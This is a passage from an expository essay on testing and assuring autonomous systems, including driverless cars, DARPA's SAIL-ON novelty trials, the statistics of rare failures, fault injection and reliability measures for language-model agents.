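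But an emergency brake helps only if it recognises the danger and stopping is the right response. Bloomfield and Rushby report that tests by the American Automobile Association found existing emergency brakes somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but completely ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. They also point out that braking does not address other hazards, such as robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. A conventional backup therefore gives strong assurance only for the hazards its simple sensors and responses cover.

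One proposal is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into much smaller pieces, called micro-ODDs, and to give each its own backup. In heavy traffic, the backup could be a forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could be a camera system that looks further ahead and reduces speed earlier. A separate detector would decide which micro-ODD the car was in and select the matching backup.

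Under this proposal, engineers can verify a backup for a narrow job more easily than one for every road. The proposal also introduces another possible fault, since a detector that mistook a junction for a motorway would select the wrong backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough to verify, perhaps without AI, but they offer this as a plausible design rather than a tested one. Their layered approach is a good answer to the demand for proof of independence, but engineers must still foresee which hazards the last backup has to handle.

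### When one strategy is enough

Modelling alone is often the right choice in a closed domain. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a run-time monitor if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can exhaustively verify the main controller. In the invented example, modelling alone is also better when fewer than about 1 task in 1,400 falls outside the model. False alarms would then cause more loss than recovery prevented, even with each unrecovered failure still counted as a loss of 100.

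A system can rely almost entirely on recovery where failures do little harm and the surroundings are hard to describe. A robot vacuum cleaner can bump into a chair, turn and carry on without a model of the furniture, but the same approach would be unacceptable for a car.

When a failure would be irreversible, designers have to rely on foresight unless a detectable and recoverable state precedes it. Auto GCAS is useful even though a crash is final, because it recovers the aircraft from the dive that would cause one. Bloomfield and Rushby define resilience as repairing the situation after a harmful failure, and say it does not directly apply to systems that are too important to fail. They suggest using resilience methods to detect near misses and give early warning, so that people can impose controls before such a system reaches a critical stage of development or deployment.

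## Testing systems for circumstances nobody foresaw

Designers who give a system both a model and a backup still need evidence that the system can cope with circumstances neither was built for. This evidence is hard to get because testers can only stage circumstances they have thought of, such as a fence or a power cut, and designers can prepare for a test once it is public.

### Hidden changes

DARPA, the agency that ran the desert race, tackled both problems in a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which ran from 2019 to 2023. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), DARPA chose ten teams to design agents and six others to invent changes that would test them. There was a firewall between the two groups, so the designers did not know what changes to prepare for.

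A trial was a series of similar tasks, such as 100 games of Monopoly. The first games followed the normal rules. The testers then changed something without telling the agent, and the change lasted for the rest of the trial. Holder and colleagues give examples from chess, where the board might gain a column or captured pieces might return after a delay. A baseline agent that could not adapt went through the same trial for comparison.

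The testers counted a trial as correctly detected if the agent reported a change after it happened and never before, so one false alarm before the change failed the whole trial. If an agent raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal games and the change comes after 50 games, it will avoid false alarms in only about 60 per cent of trials (0.99⁵⁰). It therefore cannot score much above 60 per cent, even if it never misses a change.

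Detection delay was the number of games the agent needed to detect the change, averaged over the correctly detected trials. An agent can improve this figure by missing the difficult changes. If it detects half the changes after one game and the other half after 21, its average delay is 11 games. If it never detects the difficult half, its average delay is 1 game. The delay therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of trials detected.

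Two ratios measured performance after the change:

- reaction performance = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before it
- improvement = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after).

Suppose the baseline wins 80 per cent of games before the change and 30 per cent after it, while the agent wins 60 per cent after it. The agent's reaction performance is 0.75 and its improvement is 0.67. An improvement of 0.5 would mean it did no better than the baseline. The testers also calculated improvement separately for the first and last tenths of the games after the change. An agent that is adapting should do better in the last tenth. Holder and colleagues report that some agents coped without adapting, because their methods did not depend on the details the testers had changed.

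### Detecting a change and playing well

The Monopoly trials show how far detection and performance can come apart. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe an agent that led most measures in one of the programme's evaluations. It played against three simple opponents. These are some of its results beside the best result of any rival team, in per cent:

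| Change | Detected | Best rival | Games won | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| New kinds of object or action, easy | 40 | 20 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| New kinds of object or action, hard | 48 | 24 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Altered values such as rents, medium | 90 | 90 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Altered values such as rents, hard | 75 | 20 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Rearranged properties or colour sets, hard | 32 | 20 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

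When properties were rearranged, the agent correctly detected fewer than a third of the hard changes but still won more games than it had under the normal rules. When the hard changes introduced new kinds of object or action, it detected twice as many as any rival but won only 28.9 per cent of its games, little better than the 25 per cent that four equal players would average. A rival that detected at most 24 per cent of these changes won 43.2 per cent of its games.

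The agent's design may explain part of the pattern. It kept a running estimate of quantities such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and used them to value its position. When a rent changed, it could update its estimate as soon as it saw the new one, but it had no existing estimate to update for a new kind of action. Its designers did not know what the testers would change, but they had guessed that the game's values might change.

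Holder and colleagues also conclude from the whole programme that performance after a change does not depend directly on detecting the change accurately. They add that agents that could identify the kind of change did not adapt significantly better. This is evidence against the metacognitive loop's assumption that a good diagnosis leads to a good repair. However, the evidence comes mostly from games, where an agent can often do well by playing sensibly whatever the rules are.

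Holder and colleagues concede that secrecy makes the results hard for other scientists to verify. It also hides only the particular change. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty and classify them in agreed terms, so the designers knew the types in advance. The testers had to program every change into a simulator, which limited them to what they could imagine and build.

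A test stays unfamiliar for longer if a generator produces new variations each time it is run. *NovPhy* (2023) presents such a generator for physical puzzles based on Angry Birds, and Holder and colleagues report that people still handled its novelties better than the AI agents did. But a generator can vary only what its programmers made variable, so if they left out wind, none of its puzzles will include it.

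Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues set a higher standard in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, arguing that a fully developed system should get better at handling shocks after experiencing one, as an immune system does. Testing this would require at least two surprises in succession, but each Monopoly trial contained only one.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

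Even if testers could sample every circumstance, rare failures would require enormous numbers of trials. Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

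When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that it fails at most about once in 1,000 trials. The limit of 1 in 560 for the F-16's collision-avoidance system came from applying this rule to its 1,670 test recoveries.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were then 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

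Stricter standards are far too demanding to test directly. Aviation limits failures of its most critical functions to one in a billion hours. Testing that directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one machine. Lohn calculates that an image classifier processing ten pictures a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997 per cent to meet even aviation's lowest standard of one failure in a thousand hours. By the 3/n rule, testing for that accuracy would take 108 million pictures without an error.

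Testers can reduce the testing burden by measuring a more common event that often accompanies the rare failure. Serious injuries are more frequent than deaths, for example, so a company can estimate their rate in fewer miles of driving. This substitute is useful only if it has similar causes to the rare failure.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. That is within a few million miles of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the 3/n rule applies only when there have been no deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a fatal crash in Dallas that August, in which another car struck the man first. The national death rate counts every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include such cases. With one death, the bound rises from 3/n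 to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed to match the same human rate increases to about 435 million miles.

For less extreme crashes, the evidence is already strong. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. The second estimate is based on few crashes. Waymo's percentages in an earlier edition, covering 220.6 million miles up to March, imply about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 50. Allowing for chance, the cars' underlying rate could be high enough to produce nearly 8 over that distance, which would still be about 84 per cent below the human figure.

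The injury rate for human drivers is an estimate. Police records omit many crashes, so Waymo raises the rate on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had about 73 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and uses crash reports that outsiders can check.

### Conditions missing from the sample

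A low average failure rate can hide a high rate in an uncommon condition. If a condition accounts for a share *w* of the miles driven, a fleet that drives *n* miles without a failure has driven only *wn* miles in that condition, so the bound on its failure rate there is 3/(wn). If one mile in a million passes a closed motorway ramp, 275 million miles include only 275 such miles, and the cars could still be failing on about 1 per cent of them. For a condition the fleet has never met, *w* is zero and the formula gives no bound.

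Waymo's cars have encountered this problem. The company recalled its robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Their enormous mileage had not ruled out the fault. Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers excludes motorways and covers only cities without significant snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

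The 3/n rule also assumes that trials are independent. The San Francisco power cut affected hundreds of cars at once, so it was closer to one large trial than to hundreds of small ones. The stalled cars would barely appear in statistics that count crashes. And the rule treats every mile as a test of the same system, though a company that updates its software is partly testing a new one.

The best available method is to sample rare conditions deliberately instead of waiting for them. A tester who stages 3,000 ramp closures without a failure can put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate at such closures. Getting the same evidence from ordinary driving might take billions of miles. Lohn similarly argues that developers should measure how well a system performs on out-of-distribution inputs, because detecting those inputs reveals little about what the system will do next. Both kinds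 of test require someone to choose the conditions. Evidence about any other condition comes only from use, which is a reason to introduce a system gradually and investigate its first odd failures closely.

### What counts as doing well with limited resources

Researchers often score an agent against the best possible decision. This is a poor standard for an agent with limited resources, because finding the best decision may take longer than the agent has. For example, a chess program loses if its clock runs out while it is still searching for the perfect move.

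Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a fairer standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call a program bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better, on average, over a given class of environments. In symbols, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), over all programs l that can run on machine M,

where E is the class of environments, U scores the outcomes, and V is the expected score. The definition judges the whole program, including how it spends its time, and does not ask whether each decision was the best one.

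An engineer can specify E for a mail-sorting machine by listing the envelope sizes, the handwriting styles and how often each occurs. In an open domain, nobody can complete such a list. The agent can't complete it either if the big world hypothesis is right that the world is bigger than any agent. Without E, the expected score V and the best program are both undefined.

Testers who disagree only about how common surprises are can rank the same two programs differently. Suppose program A scores 100 in familiar environments and 20 in changed ones, while program B, which spends effort on monitoring, scores 90 and 70. If a share *q* of environments have changed, A averages 100 − 80*q* and B averages 90 − 20*q*, so A is better only when *q* is below one sixth. Testers of an open domain do not know *q*, so their ranking of A and B depends on the share of changed environments they happened to include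 in the test.

The ranking can also depend on the machine, because monitoring and acting share the same limited computing time. Suppose a robot has a fixed time for each decision, and one task in five contains a fault that ruins the task unless a monitor catches it. The monitor catches every fault but uses 40 milliseconds of each decision. Each 20 milliseconds of planning halves the chance that the robot fails through bad planning.

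| Time per decision (ms) | Success without monitor (%) | Success with monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 50 |
| 80 | 75 | 75 |
| 120 | 79 | 94 |

Removing the monitor improves the robot on a slow computer, because running the monitor leaves too little time to plan. A fast computer has time for both. Two laboratories could therefore test the same designs on different computers and reach opposite conclusions, even if neither made a mistake.

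The testers allowed three hours per game of Monopoly, so Gopalakrishnan and colleagues rejected a method that simulates many possible continuations and had their agent look only one step ahead. A longer limit might have favoured a different agent.

*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) suggests saving resources by having a system check more when the current risk is high and less when it is low. This should work for risks the system recognises. But if a danger is missing from its model, the situation will look ordinary, and the system will reduce its checks just when it needs them.

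Testers can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing actual programs, using several amounts of computation and several rates of change, instead of searching for the best possible program. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) does part of this by measuring each detector's speed on fixed computing resources, along with its delay and false alarms. A table of such results is less convenient than a single score, but a buyer who knows the machine and roughly knows the setting can find the row that applies.

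### Whether the model or the recovery earned the success

An outcome alone does not show which part of a system caused it. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals, the worker answered no, and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt, so the event would not appear in crash statistics, even though the fallback to a remote worker had turned a correct stop into an illegal manoeuvre.

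The reverse happened in Santa Monica eleven days later, when a child ran into the road from behind a tall vehicle. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before hitting her, and that she had minor injuries. Waymo says its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. If that is right, the car responded fairly well in an emergency that the company's record counts as an injury.

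Engineers can separate the contributions with two techniques. In fault injection, the tester deliberately causes a fault, such as a blocked camera or a database that stops answering. Because the tester knows what went wrong and when, he or she can check whether the system detected the fault, how long it took, and whether it recovered. In an ablation, the tester switches off one part of the system and measures what changes. Together they give four results, as in this invented example of success rates in per cent:

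| | No fault | Injected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery switched on | 88 | 66 |
| Recovery switched off | 90 | 36 |

With recovery off, the model completes 36 per cent of the tasks with faults. Recovery raises that by 30 percentage points, but false alarms lower the completion rate on normal tasks by 2 points, to 88 per cent. Recovery is worth having if more than about one task in sixteen contains a fault. A tester who saw only the 88 per cent would not know that recovery had lowered it.

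Ablation works best when recovery is a separate module, like the backup controller in a Simplex design. A language-model agent plans and recovers with the same neural network, so testers can't switch off only its recovery. They can remove the software's automatic retries or hide error messages, but either change may also affect how the agent plans. Fault injection is limited to the faults testers have thought of.

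### Reliability measures for language-model agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) defines twelve measures of reliability for AI agents, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The measures fall into four groups: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to disturbances, predictability of failures, and safety, which covers how often an agent breaks rules and how bad the results are.

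Their measure of fault robustness is a ratio:

fault robustness = accuracy with injected faults / accuracy without them, up to a maximum of 1.

In the invented example, the ratio would be 66/88, or 0.75, with recovery on and 36/90, or 0.40, with recovery off. Dividing accuracy under faults by normal accuracy separates reliability from ability, so even a weak agent scores 1 if faults don't lower its accuracy.

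The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's repeated runs that succeed. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A task that always fails also scores 1, because users can plan around a failure they know is coming.

The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data, and injected faults, such as failed logins, with a probability of 0.2.

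Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still lowered many models' accuracy. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average accuracy more closely, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones. A system needs to make that distinction to use a fallback at the right time.

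Most models scored close to the maximum for fault robustness, whereas faults cut success sharply in the tool-failure studies. The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference. An agent can see a failed login or a timeout, but the damage in the tool-failure studies was greatest when a tool returned a plausible wrong value. Retrying would also overcome many of the injected faults. If each call fails independently one time in five, two attempts in a row will fail only one time in 25. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the disturbances agents meet in practice.

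Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used the other 26. An agent that is confident and right appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong, so agents looked more predictable on the corrected set. Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, and even an agent that completed all of them could have a failure rate of up to about 11 per cent on similar tasks.

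Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an average would make an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a catastrophe once look excellent. They also leave out deliberate attacks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of measures for agents, includes resistance to attacks as a separate kind of robustness. Hiring people to attack a system partly makes up for the limits of a tester's imagination, because attackers look for whatever the designers overlooked. But they look for weaknesses they can exploit, so they may have no reason to try half-empty databases or unusual weather.

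### Reading recovery from task length

Some analysts hope to learn about how AI systems recover from failure by looking at how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. It estimates a model's 50 per cent horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length it completes 80 per cent of the time.

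Suppose an agent makes errors at a constant rate λ and never recovers from one. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is e^(−λt). Its 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which that chance is 0.5, is 0.693/λ, and its 80 per cent horizon is 0.223/λ. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, whatever the error rate.

On the older of METR's two sets of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, failed more short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, and its success rate then fell more slowly as tasks got longer. Its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, whereas a constant error rate would have put it at about 93 minutes.

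It is tempting to credit recovery, since a long task gives an agent more time to find and repair its mistakes. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same ratio with no recovery at all. Suppose that 40 per cent of tasks at every length are hard for the model, with an error rate that halves its chance of success every 30 minutes. The other 60 per cent are easy, and its chance of success on them halves only every 18 hours. Overall success is then

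0.4 × 0.5^(t/30) + 0.6 × 0.5^(t/1080), with t in minutes.

The average success rate in the example falls to 80 per cent at about 28 minutes and to 50 per cent at about 4 hours 46 minutes, very close to the measured values. The example assumes that the model never recovers from a fatal error. The model fails nearly all the hard tasks once they last a few hours, but its success on the easy ones keeps the average up.

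A ratio of 0.32 would not rule out recovery either. An agent that makes ten serious errors an hour and repairs nine of them has the same rate of fatal errors as one that makes a single error an hour and repairs none, so their success rates would be identical at every task length. METR also derives both horizons from one smooth curve fitted to a model's results, so the ratio describes the slope of that curve rather than comparing two independent measurements.

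Tests of newer agents have not settled the question. Rabanser and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no systematic link between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA's tasks. This is only weak evidence that agents recover no better on harder tasks, because most models were already near the maximum for fault robustness, which left little room for a link to appear. A more informative experiment would use short and long versions of the same task and inject faults that agents often fail to repair. If agents repaired more of these faults in the long versions, the extra time would be the likely reason.
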